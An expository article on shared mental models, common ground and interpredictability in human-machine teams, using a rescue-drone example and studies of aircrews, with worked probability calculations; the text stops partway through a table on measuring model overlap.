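# Shared Mental Models in Human-Machine Teams: What They Are and How They Enable Interpredictability

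## What mental models, shared mental models and interpredictability are

A shared mental model is the overlap, or at least the compatibility, between team members' understanding of their task and of each other. Psychologists who studied expert crews proposed the idea around 1990, and researchers have since applied it to teams that include machines (automation, robots and AI agents). People whose understanding matches can anticipate one another, so they need to talk less to work together.

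*Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) describes an exchange between two anesthesiologists during surgery to clip a brain aneurysm, a weak bulge in an artery. The supervising doctor left during a quiet stretch to check on another case, and while he was away the patient's heart rate fell too low (bradycardia). The resident treated it and paged him, but the treatment overshot, and when the supervisor returned, the monitors showed the heart beating too fast (tachycardia). "Nice and tachycardic," he said. The resident answered, "Yeah, well, better than nice and bradycardic." An outsider would not have understood this, but it told the supervisor that the fast rate had followed a slow one. In this operation, a fast heart rate is preferable to a slow one, so the two could go straight on to asking why the rate had dropped.

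### From Craik to Rouse and Morris

The two doctors relied partly on knowledge they had brought into the room, and knowledge of that kind is usually called a mental model. The idea goes back at least to the psychologist Kenneth Craik. In *The Nature of Explanation*, Craik (1943) started from the fact that thought can predict events, and he divided prediction into three steps. A person translates something in the world into symbols such as words or numbers, reasons from those symbols to others, and translates the result back into the world, for instance by building a bridge to the design.

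Craik noticed that some machines do the same. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor is a set of pulleys on levers. It looks nothing like a tide, but it combines oscillations of several frequencies, and their sum closely follows the water level at a given place. It is a model because it has a similar "relation-structure" to the tide, meaning that it works in the same way in the respects that matter. Craik hypothesized that the nervous system also models things this way. An organism that carries a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions can try out alternatives in its head and react to a situation before it arises. He cautioned that any model is bound to break down somewhere because it is different from the thing it models.

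A mental model is the mechanism by which a person describes a system's purpose and form, explains how it works and what it is doing, and predicts what it will do next. This definition, which team researchers later adopted, comes from *On Looking into the Black Box* (Rouse and Morris, 1985). The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird had developed a theory of mental models and popularized the term in the early 1980s, but engineers who studied how people steer vehicles and supervise plants had by then been using the notion for about twenty years. Rouse and Morris thought it had been used "blithely", and they found surprisingly few definitions. They compared why different fields invoked mental models and based their own definition on the three purposes those fields shared, which were describing, explaining and predicting.

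This definition covers what a mental model is for but leaves open what it is made of. Rouse and Morris were not fully satisfied with it. If a mental model is simply whatever somebody knows about a system, research on mental models can only discover that "humans have to know something in order to perform their tasks", and they conceded that their own wording did not fully escape this problem. But it does identify particular kinds of knowledge by their use, which is enough to work with.

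Mental models are also simplified and long-lasting, two properties that come up throughout the literature. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022), a review of the field, collects examples of both. Jay Forrester, the founder of system dynamics, remarked in 1971 that nobody has a city or a government in his head, only selected concepts and relationships that represent it. Mental models are held in long-term memory and change slowly, and they can be wrong for years without doing harm. The cognitive scientist Donald Norman described people who clear a calculator many more times than they need to, a habit that always works even though their model of the calculator is poor.

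### Extending the model to a team

Rouse and Morris were concerned with one person and one system. In 1990 Janis Cannon-Bowers, Eduardo Salas and Sharolyn Converse extended the idea to teams. They wanted to explain how expert crews, as Cannon-Bowers and Salas later put it, "can often coordinate their behavior without the need to communicate". *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork*, by DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, quotes this remark as the origin of this line of research. Cannon-Bowers and her colleagues proposed that crew members can do this because they already hold similar models of the job and of one another, draw similar expectations from them, and act on those expectations.

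Some evidence for this was already lying about. Stout, Cannon-Bowers and Salas, in *The Role of Shared Mental Models in Developing Team Situational Awareness*, point to a study from 1952 in which Hemphill and Rush gave B-29 bomber crews a multiple-choice exam on the duties of seven other crew members. Those who scored better also received better ratings for their performance as crews. (A correlation like this cannot show whether knowing the other jobs made the crews good or whether good crews picked up the other jobs along the way.)

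A crew member has to understand more than one system, including the task and their colleagues, so Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse proposed four mental models in *Shared mental models in expert team decision making* (1993). The table follows the summary of these models in Lim and Klein's *Team mental models and team performance* (2006). The examples are invented and involve a rescue worker searching a hillside with a drone whose software flags possible survivors.

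| Model | What it covers | What the rescue worker knows |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Procedures, strategies, conditions, contingencies | How to search the hillside in strips, and what to do if fog comes down |
| Equipment | The technology and how it works | How long the battery lasts in the cold |
| Team interaction | Responsibilities, norms, patterns of communication | The drone flags a warm spot, then hovers until the worker confirms or dismisses it |
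| Team | Teammates' knowledge, skills, strengths and weaknesses | The software tends to miss people under dense trees |

The scheme fits a human crew well because the crew's equipment is separate from its members. The drone is both equipment and teammate, so its battery life belongs under equipment and its blind spot under team, even though both are facts about the same device.

Later researchers mostly work with two models instead of four. In *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance*, Mathieu, Heffner and colleagues (2000) grouped the task and equipment models as knowledge of taskwork and the other two as knowledge of teamwork, and measured the two separately in 56 pairs of undergraduates who flew simulated combat missions. In this wider sense, a task model is what a member knows about the work, including its goals, procedures, equipment and possible outcomes.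 A team model is what a member knows about the others, including their roles, capabilities, habits and ways of communicating. The drone still fits partly in each, so a workable rule is to put what the worker must know to operate it in the task model, and what the worker must know to anticipate its choices in the team model.

### What "shared" means

A team has no single mind, so it is not obvious where a team's mental model could be. Klimoski and Mohammed took up this problem in *Team Mental Model: Construct or Metaphor?* (1994). A construct is something researchers can define, measure and use to explain results, while a metaphor is only a suggestive way of talking. They saw much enthusiasm for what they considered an updated version of the old notion of a group mind, without the conceptual work to support it. They tried to supply some of that work, and thought the idea could help explain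 team performance. The title of a later review of the research, *Metaphor no more* (2010), implies that the idea had become a construct.

That confidence is justified only if somebody has compared the members' models. According to *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams*, many experiments skip this comparison and assume that giving a team cross-training or a common display produces a shared model. Some work on robots makes a worse mistake and treats the shared model as a component inside a single robot. A robot can have a very detailed model of its human partner that is entirely wrong, so we can only tell whether a model is shared by comparing the models of two or more members.

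How team members' mental models must relate to each other is harder to define, partly because "shared" is ambiguous. It can mean that each person has the whole of something, as with a shared belief, or that each has only a part, as with a shared dessert. *Measuring Team Knowledge* (Cooke, Salas and colleagues, 2000) uses the term "team knowledge" instead to avoid this ambiguity.

Hardly anyone thinks that teammates should hold identical models. Klimoski and Mohammed called completely overlapping models dysfunctional, and Cannon-Bowers and her co-authors suspected that beyond some point more overlap leads to groupthink, where a group settles on a view that nobody in it has tested. Also, people form teams because a job is too big for one person, and they would gain little by dividing it if everyone still had to know everything.

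A weaker reading of "shared" is that the models partly overlap, with team members having some knowledge in common and a good deal of expertise of their own. An even weaker reading is that the models are compatible, meaning that they differ in content but fit together. Cooke and colleagues use the example of a surgical team, in which the nurse doesn't need to understand everything the surgeon knows, but what the nurse knows has to be compatible with it. Stout and colleagues use the example of a fighter aircraft crew in which a flight officer runs the radar. The pilot doesn't need to know in detail how the radar works, but he should understand when crucial flight information is missing from the radar scope so that he can supply it.

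Finally, a team can divide knowledge among its members. In the 1980s, the psychologist Daniel Wegner described this as transactive memory, in which people use one another as memory aids. Not everyone has to know a fact, as long as whoever needs it knows whom to ask. Other researchers used the idea to explain why teams that trained together did better than teams whose members had trained individually. Research on transactive memory and research on shared mental models developed separately, and only four of the 65 studies of team cognition that DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus collected examined both. The separation looks somewhat artificial, because dividing knowledge works only if the members agree on who knows what.

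The mental models of a person and a machine can usually be compatible at best. The drone's software has a trained image classifier and a map, while the rescue worker has years of experience and a description of the missing man. No amount of practice will make their models the same, but they can still form compatible expectations.

### Situation awareness

A mental model differs from situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is happening now and what is about to happen. The standard definition of situation awareness, from the engineer Mica Endsley, has three levels: perceiving the elements of one's surroundings, comprehending what they mean, and projecting their status into the near future. The two are easily confused because these levels resemble describing, explaining and predicting, which people do with a mental model. But a mental model stays in long-term memory, while situation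 awareness arises when somebody applies a model to the facts of the moment, and it goes out of date as soon as those facts change. In the operating theatre, the knowledge that a slow heart is the worse danger in aneurysm surgery was part of the supervisor's mental model, and he kept it wherever he was. Knowing that this patient's heart had just slowed and then sped up was a matter of situation awareness, which he had lost by leaving the room.

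A person can have a mental model of a system but lack awareness of its current state, as when a pilot knows how an autopilot behaves but not that it is off. Stout and colleagues recall Eastern Airlines Flight 401, which crashed in the Florida Everglades in December 1972. The crew had become preoccupied with a faulty landing-gear light and did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged.

Awareness depends on the mental model more than the reverse. With a good model, a person knows which instruments to look at and can fill in what they have not had time to check, so awareness suffers when the model is bad. Cooke and colleagues similarly distinguish the team mental model, which members bring from training and experience, from the team situation model, which develops while they work.

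### Common ground

Common ground is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that parties hold mutually and keep updating as they work. The term comes from research on conversation, especially by the psychologist Herbert Clark, and Klein and colleagues extended it to coordination in general. To hold knowledge mutually, the parties must have the same knowledge and be assured that they share it. Klein and colleagues borrow an example in which Bob doesn't know the way home from a party and plans to follow Alice's car. Suppose a go-between tells Alice about the plan, but Bob never learns whether she accepted. Their mental models of the drive may match, but without that assurance, Bob may decide that Alice is lost when she turns down a lot of side streets, and stop following her. If Bob takes a wrong turn, Alice may conclude that he has found his way and drive off.

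Common ground also differs from a shared mental model in that it takes continual work. Klein and colleagues describe it as a process of "communicating, testing, updating, tailoring, and repairing mutual understandings", not a state of having the same knowledge. It draws on what the parties knew beforehand, what has happened publicly since they began, and the visible state of the work. Shared mental models belong mainly to that prior knowledge, which includes general procedures and what the parties know about each other's training and habits. The resident's joke about bradycardia repaired common ground by telling the supervisor about something that had happened while he was out. How much of this work a team needs varies. Nods are enough for two people chatting, but two people negotiating a contract will want firmer evidence that they have understood each other.

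### Interpredictability

Interpredictability means that each party can predict the others' actions well enough to plan its own. Klein and colleagues count it among the requirements of joint activity, in which the parties intend to work together and their actions depend on one another. Each party has to predict what the others will do and also act in ways they can predict. Often the parties need to predict the timing of an action as well as the action itself. For example, a relay runner waiting for the baton needs to judge when it will arrive, and starts later if the incoming runner looks tired.

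Shared mental models are one source of interpredictability among several. Drivers on a highway don't know one another's strengths and weaknesses, but they can still predict each other at high speed from traffic rules, turn signals and brake lights. A driver rushing someone to hospital may turn on the emergency blinkers to warn others not to expect normal driving. When people do share a script, they can also learn from what a colleague doesn't do. If the procedure is to do X on seeing Y, and a colleague hasn't done X, then Y is probably not there.

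We often predict what other people will do by assuming that they see events as we do and will react as we would. Klein and colleagues consider this reasonable in many settings, though less powerful than imagining events from the other person's point of view. The assumption is much riskier when the partner is a machine. For example, a rescue worker who would never overlook a bright jacket under a tree may assume that a drone will not either.

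### How a machine can hold a model of a teammate

Interpredictability requires people and machines to predict each other, so a predictable machine provides only half of it. A thermostat, for example, is easy to predict but doesn't predict what its user will do. To predict a person's actions, a machine must have some model of that person, though "model" may be only a figure of speech here.

Craik would probably have accepted that a machine can have a mental model. His examples included the tide predictor and the anti-aircraft predictor, which calculated where a piloted aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. Rouse and Morris wrote their definition for humans, but it defines a mental model by what it does, and a machine can generate descriptions and predictions whether or not it has a mind. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* describes a 2010 analysis by Catholijn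 Jonker and colleagues that takes this approach and treats people and AI agents interchangeably. In that analysis, two parties' models are shared to the extent that the parties give the same answers to questions about the task and the team.

In an operational sense, a machine has a model of a teammate if it keeps a lasting representation of that person, uses it to predict what the person will do or need, and acts differently depending on the prediction. A drone that records how long its operator usually takes to check a flagged image, and spaces its alerts to match, meets this standard. So does a drone whose designer entered a fixed figure of ten seconds, although that model is crude and may be badly wrong for a tired operator. A lift door that reopens when somebody blocks the beam does not meet the standard, because it responds to the person without predicting anything. Much of the older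 work on adaptive automation used models that met the standard but were narrow. Those systems inferred a person's workload from their behaviour and adjusted the automation to keep that workload tolerable, but they generally did not represent what the person knew or was trying to achieve.

It can be hard to identify the representation in a large neural network. When it is, the evidence has to come from behaviour, which is also how researchers study people. Cooke and colleagues assumed very little about the form knowledge takes in human teams and relied on what members' actions reveal about it.

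Researchers disagree about whether to call the machine a teammate. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman advises designers against it because he thinks the word promises more than they can deliver. He prefers terms such as "supertools" and "active appliances", which make it clear that the person is in control. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), by contrast, notes that armed forces have long worked with animals, and proposes judging team membership by what an actor does, needs to know and contributes. A soldier's map fails that test because it has no interdependent role, but an AI system with some autonomy could pass without having the same responsibility or authority as the human. The report acknowledges that the AI systems of the time fell substantially short of its criteria. The dispute matters less for prediction than one might expect. Drivers on a highway have to predict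 each other without being a team, and somebody who works with one of Shneiderman's active appliances still has to know what it will do next.

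## From shared knowledge to predictions about performance, help and failure

A relay runner waiting for the baton has to start running before it arrives, because the two runners must make the exchange within a short stretch of track and lose time unless both are close to full speed. From practice she knows how fast her teammate usually finishes and how he will hold out the baton. During the race she watches for things she could not learn in practice, such as how ragged his form is that day and whether a rival is closing on him. She uses both kinds of knowledge to predict the next few seconds and decide when to start running. Klein and colleagues, who use this example, add that the coach cannot make this decision for her, because instructions about exactly when to make the exchange would only confuse the runners.

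### Running the model forward

Anyone who uses a mental model of a teammate goes through much the same steps. They start from lasting knowledge of the teammate's goal, role and capabilities, and add what they can see of the teammate's present condition and the state of the work. They run the model forward to see what is likely to follow, and then change their own plan to fit. In the notation of probability, the forecast is

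P(action | goal, role, capability, situation)

which reads "the probability of an action, given the goal, the role, the capability and the situation". The situation includes both the state of the work and the teammate's condition. Nobody works out a number for this in the middle of a race, and Klein and colleagues don't use the notation. But it makes plain that a forecast depends on several pieces of knowledge at once, and that an error in any of them can spoil it.

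Suppose a search drone has just finished one strip of a hillside. A rescue worker who knows only that its goal is to cover the whole slope will expect it to start on the next strip. Another worker also knows that the drone needs a third of its battery to get home, and can see that it has little more than that left. She will expect it to turn back, so she walks to the landing spot with a fresh battery. The first worker, who lacks this information, has in effect averaged over all the battery levels the drone might have, so his prediction is right for a typical flight but wrong for this one.

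Some kinds of knowledge are more useful than others for making predictions with a mental model. Stout and colleagues distinguish static knowledge of facts and procedures from "strategic knowledge," which includes knowing which cues should trigger which responses, what to do if a first solution fails, and how to manage when information is missing. A crew member who knows every colleague's duties and the normal order of tasks may still be unable to predict what a colleague will do when an engine fails. Strategic knowledge makes that prediction possible, which is why Stout and colleagues think it matters most when conditions change quickly.

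People do some of this with human partners without any effort. Sebanz and Knoblich (2009), in *Prediction in Joint Action*, describe experiments in which people saw a picture of a red or green ring and a finger pointing left or right. People who had to press a left key for red and a right key for green were slower when the finger pointed the wrong way, even though its direction was irrelevant to the task. When the experimenters split the task between two people with one key each, they were still slower when the finger pointed at the other person, although neither now had to choose between keys. The effect disappeared when people did their half of the task alone. Apparently they were keeping track of their partner's task, although they gained nothing from it, and they did so even when they could not see each other.

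Sebanz and Knoblich mention unpublished data in which the effect also disappeared when a machine controlled the partner's actions. The evidence is thin and comes from a simple task with two keys, but it fits the view of Klein and colleagues that people can seldom predict software agents from their own reactions. If so, people have to deliberately learn things about a machine that they would partly know about a person without trying.

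### The Basic Compact

Somebody who may leave at any moment is hard to predict. Klein, Feltovich, Bradshaw and Woods (2005) argue that joint activity depends on a "Basic Compact", a usually tacit agreement to take part and do the coordinating that this requires. The parties set aside some short-term aims for longer-term ones, try to detect and repair misunderstandings, keep themselves reasonably predictable, and tell the others before they drop out. They don't have to like each other or even have a common goal. For example, two people in an angry argument keep to the compact as long as both want the argument to continue.

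When Alice agrees to lead Bob home in a convoy, the compact requires her to give up a faster trip to make herself easy to follow. She drives more slowly, doesn't manoeuvre around knots of traffic, and passes up a shorter route because it is more complicated.

Parties have to keep renewing the compact, and it can be weak. Klein and colleagues give the example of international peacekeeping missions, whose members may be far apart and come from different cultures. Some teams choose simple plans because they know they could not manage complicated interactions. This seems sensible, since a simple plan requires fewer predictions.

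To carry out the compact, the parties need interpredictability, common ground and directability. Directability is their ability to change one another's actions as conditions and priorities change. Klein and colleagues say that if one partner's actions have no effect on the other, the two are not coordinating, even if they share a workspace. The three requirements also depend on each other. Partners base much of their predictions about each other on common ground. A prediction can show that a partner needs redirecting, and redirecting the partner changes the prediction.

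Klein and colleagues list five kinds of mutual knowledge that matter most for common ground, and these correspond closely to the terms of the formula. Knowing each participant's role and goals, including their commitment to the joint effort, supplies the first two terms, and knowing their skills supplies capability. Knowing which routines the team can execute narrows the range of actions to consider. The fifth kind is knowledge of each participant's "stance", such as how tired they are, how much time pressure they feel and what else is competing for their attention. Stance is part of the situation, and knowledge of it is the most likely of the five to be out of date.

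Klein and colleagues saw that a machine's duty to be predictable conflicts with its autonomy and intelligence, which let it handle cases its designers did not foresee but also make its behaviour harder to predict. One remedy is to set policies, which are limits on an agent's behaviour that a separate mechanism enforces, so even a faulty agent cannot bypass them. In the formula, a policy sets the probability of the forbidden actions to zero, and people can rely on that without understanding how the rest of the agent works.

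The conflict also appears when a machine adapts to its user, which requires inferring what the user wants. The more the machine adjusts to the user's working style, the more reluctant the user may be to adjust in turn, because the machine keeps changing. Each is trying to predict behavior that changes in response to the prediction. Alice and Bob avoid this problem because only Alice chooses the route.

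Klein and colleagues thought that no automation of their time, or on the horizon, could enter fully into the compact. At best, they imagined future agents taking part as a young child does, literally and with little feel for nuance. Agents that use ordinary language can now do several of the things Klein and colleagues listed, such as accepting a role or reporting that they cannot finish a task. But prediction depends on whether people can count on agents to do these things every time, which the ability alone does not guarantee.

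### Three forecasts

Team members need to predict how well and how fast their teammates will perform. Klein and colleagues say that parties have to estimate, among other things, how long an action will take, how difficult it is and what skill it needs. Sebanz and Knoblich observe that some joint actions allow a timing margin of only a few hundred milliseconds or less, too short for talking. Two people spreading a blanket over a bed have to lift it at the same time, or it slips out of someone's hands. In slower work, a bad estimate mostly leads to waiting. A searcher who expects the drone's images ten minutes too early waits on the hillside, and one who expects them too late leaves the drone hovering.

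Accurate expectations of this kind seem to go with good performance. Stout and colleagues cite a 1974 study in which Cream found that members of more effective aircrews had more accurate information about what one another's jobs required. He concluded that this knowledge let them form more accurate expectations of each other's actions, but he did not measure those expectations.

People also need to predict when a teammate will need help. Backup behaviour means helping or covering for a teammate, ideally before being asked. Salas, Sims and Burke (2005), in *Is There a "Big Five" in Teamwork?*, count it among five core components of teamwork, along with leadership, adaptability, team orientation and monitoring one another's performance. They list shared mental models among the mechanisms that support these components. Shared models help with backup because a teammate who has gone quiet and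 is staring at a screen may be overloaded or just concentrating, and only somebody who knows what the job demands at that point can tell which. Paris, Salas and Cannon-Bowers (2000), in *Teamwork in multi-person systems*, also say that shared models help members recognise what a teammate is responsible for and needs to know, work out what is going wrong, and give support.

Help can also come at a bad time. Flight controllers at NASA's Johnson Space Center talk over "voice loops", audio channels that colleagues on other subsystems can hear. Klein and colleagues report that a controller who needed to contact somebody outside her immediate team would first listen to that person's loop to judge how busy they were, which reduced unnecessary interruptions. She was predicting both what her colleague needed and whether they could take in her message.

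Weak evidence suggests that teams that plan well also give better backup. Sterling and Lickteig, in *Command and Control Planning and Teamwork* (2000), studied 14 US Army command and staff personnel, in four groups, over six simulated missions. The participants rated their own planning, and observers rated their teamwork. When both sets of ratings were split into high and low, planning and backup agreed in 17 of 21 comparisons. However, all the data came from the same four groups, and the two that observers rated higher contained the most senior and experienced people, who might have been better at both planning and backup. One of the other groups gave its own planning the highest score of all, but observers rated its backup poorly.

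The hardest thing to predict about a teammate is where it may fail, because its average performance reveals little about that. Suppose a drone's software spots 95 of every 100 people it flies over on a hillside, and the five it misses are all under dense trees. The 95% rate predicts its performance well over the whole hillside but very badly in the wood at the bottom. To predict failure, a rescue worker has to know the drone's error boundary, which separates the cases it handles correctly from those it gets wrong, and which side of that boundary the current case is on.

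Klein and colleagues give an example of a failure that a user could predict by knowing how the machine was designed. The online route planners of 2004 could find the fastest or shortest route, or avoid highways, but they could not find the least confusing route. Which route is least confusing depends on what the traveller already knows about the area and which landmarks they are likely to recognise, and the planners had no information about either. A user who understood this would know in advance when to ask a friend for directions.

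People can also catch a failure as it starts. Sebanz and Knoblich argue that people who know a partner's task can compare what the partner is doing with a simulation of what the partner should be doing, then compensate for the error or act to prevent it. Sometimes the partner departs from the prediction and gets a better result, and then the observer needs to correct their own idea of the task.

### Reading silence

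The meaning of a colleague's silence depends on the script the parties share about who is expected to do what and when. If Alice has promised to signal before she leaves the convoy and Bob has seen no signal, he can assume that she is still leading him. But if the drone must report every five minutes even when nothing has changed, a missing report suggests trouble.

Klein and colleagues say such expectations can come from explicit agreement, convention, precedent from earlier in the same job, or what they call salience, where the work itself makes the next step obvious. In surgery, for instance, exposing a certain piece of anatomy can show everybody in the room what comes next. Klein and colleagues think highly practised teams coordinate mainly by salience, which would explain why such teams can say so little to each other.

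Silence is strong evidence of failure only if it is much more common during failures than during normal operation. For example, a coordinator running a search from a base camp might have learned three facts about her drone. It fails to complete its search in 40% of gusty flights. When it fails, it misses its scheduled report 80% of the time. When it is flying normally, it still misses a report in 10% of flights, perhaps because a ridge blocks the radio. The table shows what she should expect from 100 gusty flights.

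| | Silent | Reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone fails | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Drone flies normally | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Total | 38 | 62 | 100 |

Today is gusty, and the drone's report is overdue. Of the 38 silent flights in the table, 32 are failures, so the chance of failure is 32/38, or about 84%. If the drone had reported on time, the chance would be 8/62, or about 13%. If it were silent equally often in good flights and bad ones, her estimate would have stayed at 40%.

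Whether she should send somebody to cover the drone's area depends on how much search time each choice would lose. If sending backup takes 5 minutes of search time and a failure nobody catches wastes 30, then doing nothing loses 30*p* minutes on average, where *p* is the chance of failure. Backup is worth sending when 30*p* is more than 5, or when *p* is above about 17%, so she sends it at 84%.

A second coordinator at the same camp believes that the drone fails in 10% of flights, and he doesn't treat a late report as a sign of failure. His estimate stays at 10%, below the threshold, so he doesn't send anyone. His figure may be correct as an average. If a fifth of all flights are gusty, and the drone fails in 40% of those and 2% of calm ones, it fails in roughly 10% of flights overall. But he doesn't account for the wind. Either piece of missing knowledge would have changed his mind. Knowing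 how gusts affect the drone would have raised his estimate to 40%, even if he ignored the late report. Knowing what a late report implies would have raised it from 10% to 47%, even if he ignored the wind.

The first coordinator already forecast a 40% chance of failure before the report was due, which was reason enough to send backup on every gusty flight. An on-time report lowers that chance to 13%, so she can hold back. Over 100 gusty flights, she loses an average of 12 minutes per flight if she never sends backup, 5 if she always does, and 4.3 if she sends it only when the drone is silent. Most of the gain comes from knowing how the drone behaves in wind, and a smaller part from knowing how to read its reports.

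### Anticipation in place of requests

A team member who can predict what a teammate will need can provide it before being asked. Team researchers call this implicit coordination. Most use a definition from a 1999 study by Entin and Serfaty, who contrasted anticipating teammates' needs with responding to their requests. Under this definition, implicit coordination can include messages, as long as nobody requested them. Sterling and Lickteig describe the contrast as "pushing" information to teammates instead of leaving them to "pull" it.

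Hoeft (2006), in *Investigating The Mechanisms That Drive Implicit Coordination In Teams*, traces the idea to an experiment that Kleinman and Serfaty published in 1989. Pairs had to destroy incoming threats with limited resources, which they could pass to each other. At a slow or moderate pace, they talked about what they needed. When the pace rose, they talked less and requests fell sharply, yet they performed as well as before, and in the better teams nearly every transfer was made without a request. Kleinman and Serfaty attributed this to "mutual mental models", but only after the fact.

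Later researchers summarised such behaviour with an anticipation ratio, which divides transfers by requests. Entin and Serfaty found higher ratios in better teams. Hoeft warns that the ratio can hide differences in how teams communicate, since it rises both when people ask for less and when they offer more. For example, a team with 30 transfers and 10 requests scores 3, as does a team with 15 transfers and 5 requests.

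The pattern has held up in a quite different task. Butchibabu and colleagues, in *Implicit Coordination Strategies for Effective Team Communication* (2016), had 13 teams of four steer simulated robots through nine rooms to collect coloured blocks. The players could see only the blocks in their own room, could not see one another or speak, and communicated by choosing from a menu of messages. On the medium and hard tasks, the five fastest teams volunteered more and had higher anticipation ratios than the five slowest. On the easy task, which was to fetch six blue blocks, the two groups volunteered information at similar rates. (The fast teams also had more deliveries to announce in any given minute, which could raise their rate of messages but not the ratio.)

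Butchibabu and colleagues also looked at the information people volunteered. Some messages concerned blocks the team needed next, such as where to find a yellow one, while others were status updates like "I am in Room A1". On the hardest task, where the blocks had to arrive in an irregular order of colours, the fastest teams sent more messages about upcoming blocks. This is plausible, because knowing what a teammate will do next is more useful for planning than knowing where they are. But the evidence is weak, because the p-value was 0.039 and the researchers had set a threshold of 0.017 to allow for multiple comparisons.

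Good teams anticipate, but it is less clear that they do so because their mental models match. Stout, Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Milanovich tried to connect the two in *Planning shared mental models and coordinated performance* (1999), an experiment with a simple helicopter simulation. Teams that planned better had more similar mental models, communicated more efficiently when the workload was high, and coordinated better. According to Hoeft, however, the same experiment found no significant relationship between how similar the models were and how much information people gave in advance. Both findings can be true if planning improves model similarity and communication separately. A 2004 study of nuclear power plant crews also found no link between shared models and how much information the crews had to collect.

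An experiment by Volpe and colleagues (1996), which Stout and colleagues summarise, gives better evidence that knowledge of a teammate leads to anticipation. The researchers gave some pairs more knowledge of each other's jobs, then had all the pairs fly a simulator. The better-informed pairs volunteered information more often, although they did not talk more overall, and they performed better. Because the researchers varied the knowledge themselves, differences in talent are unlikely to explain the results.

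Hoeft then tested what triggers anticipation, using 60 pairs who had to plan routes for an unmanned aircraft and an unmanned ground vehicle. The quality of a person's own model of the task best predicted whether that person would start to coordinate implicitly. The actual similarity between the partners' models was a weaker predictor, as was the similarity they believed they had. But pairs who were wrong about whether they shared a model tended to communicate more.

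This fits the drone example. The first coordinator did better because what she knew about the drone was true, and the second would have done no better if a colleague had also believed his figure of 10%. Matching models are more likely to matter for the teammate receiving help. Hoeft points out that an unrequested act helps only if the teammate recognises it, interprets it correctly and uses it. For example, a searcher who finds a fresh battery at the landing spot has to realise what it is for.

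### When a good model is not enough

A forecast also needs current information. If the wind over the hillside drops without the first coordinator noticing, she will keep treating silence as an 84% chance of failure. In calm air, where the drone fails in 2% of flights, silence should raise her estimate to only 14%, and sending backup is no longer worth it. Her model of the drone is still correct, but she has put the wrong weather into it. Good aircrews seem to guard against this mistake. In a 1991 simulator study that Stout and colleagues describe, Mosier and Chidester watched crews deal with abnormal situations. The crews made quick decisions based on a few critical facts, then kept gathering information and rechecking what they had, apparently to make sure the situation had not changed.

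Sometimes a task changes so much that the team's shared mental model no longer fits it. *Building team effectiveness through adaptation*, a theoretical article, argues that the team then has to change how much it relies on anticipation. Members do better to coordinate mostly implicitly while carrying out a task and to talk more between periods of action. If they keep using an outdated model to anticipate what others need, they will send one another the wrong information without being asked. Such misunderstandings are one way common ground breaks down.

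A correct forecast is useful only to someone who can act on it. The 17% threshold applies only if backup always arrives in time. If it does so only half the time, backup saves an average of 15 minutes instead of 30, and the coordinator should send it only when the chance of failure is above 33%. If the chance of arriving in time is below one in six, backup isn't worth sending even when she is certain that the drone has failed.

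Airline pilots met this problem in a simulator study by Sarter and Woods (2000), which Klein and colleagues recount. The pilots had programmed the flight automation with altitude limits for their descent when air traffic control moved them to a different runway. A human colleague would have kept the limits, which did not depend on the runway. The automation deleted them when the pilots entered the change, and the only sign was that two indications vanished from the display. Of 18 experienced pilots, four never noticed or understood what had happened. The other 14 noticed at some point, but 12 of them were too late to recover before the aircraft broke the limits.

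## Measuring overlap, and what it predicts in human teams

To compare the quality of a person's own model with the match between partners, Hoeft had to measure both, which is difficult because nobody can observe a mental model directly. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* cites Donald Norman's distinction between a system, its designer's model of it, the user's mental model, and the researcher's model of the user's mental model. Every published score describes the researcher's model. To produce a score, researchers first elicit each team member's model by having the person express it in a form others can examine. They then compare the results across the team.

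### Eliciting a model

Most researchers ask people how concepts from their work fit together. In a similarity-rating task, the researcher chooses the concepts and each team member rates how closely every pair is related. For *n* concepts there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 5 concepts need 10 ratings and 14 need 91. Lim and Klein had each soldier in their study rate 91 pairs of statements about taskwork and 91 about teamwork. One taskwork statement was that members understand each other's tasks, and one teamwork statement was that they trust each other.

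A program called Pathfinder can turn one person's ratings into a network. It treats the ratings as distances, with closely related concepts close together, and keeps a direct link between two concepts only if no route through other concepts is shorter. In an example from Lim and Klein, A and B are 1 unit apart, B and C are 3 apart, and A and C are 5 apart. The route from A to C through B is only 4 units, so Pathfinder drops the direct link between A and C. This is meant to keep the essential links and remove noise from the raw ratings.

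Other methods have people lay out the structure themselves. In concept mapping, a person arranges concepts, for instance by putting each crew member's actions in order. In card sorting, a person sorts concept cards into piles, and two people's models match to the extent that they put the same cards together. These tasks can become unmanageable in a large team. Lim and Klein mention a laboratory study in which people described the ideal sequence of actions for themselves and each teammate. Lim and Klein thought this was feasible for teams of up to three with well-defined tasks, but far too demanding for an infantry section.

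Questionnaires are easier to give. People rate their agreement with statements about the work, or answer test questions. But a questionnaire may show that two searchers both know wind and battery charge matter, and not whether either connects the two. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010), in *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models*, describe this as the difference between the content of knowledge and its structure.

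Researchers who supply the concepts can find only what they thought to ask about. Some instead let people describe the work in their own words and analyse the descriptions. This avoids the problem but takes more interpretation. Questions can also change the model they are meant to measure. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* gives the example of asking how fast a car can accelerate, which suggests that acceleration is important. Researchers can avoid asking questions by watching people work, but someone may respond slowly because their model is poor or just because they are tired. Cooke and colleagues say that each method suits a different kind of knowledge, and think that measuring even one aspect of team knowledge will probably take several methods.

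### From two maps to one score

Suppose two teammates search hillsides with a drone, and each makes a map of five concepts: wind (a), battery drain (b), the drone returning early (c), a missed person (d) and a second search (e). Member A links wind with battery drain (ab), battery drain with an early return (bc), an early return with a missed person (cd), and a missed person with a second search (de). Member B has the same links, except that B links an early return with a second search (ce) instead of a missed person.

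Lim and Klein score two maps with the formula

similarity = X / (T − X)

where X is the number of links the maps have in common and T is the total number of links in both. A and B have three links in common and eight in total, so their similarity is 3/(8 − 3), or 0.60. In other words, they share three of the five distinct links that appear on either map.

Another method compares the maps one concept at a time. For each concept, it divides the number of neighbours the concept has in both maps by the number it has in at least one.

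| Concept | Neighbours on A's map | Neighbours on B's map | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
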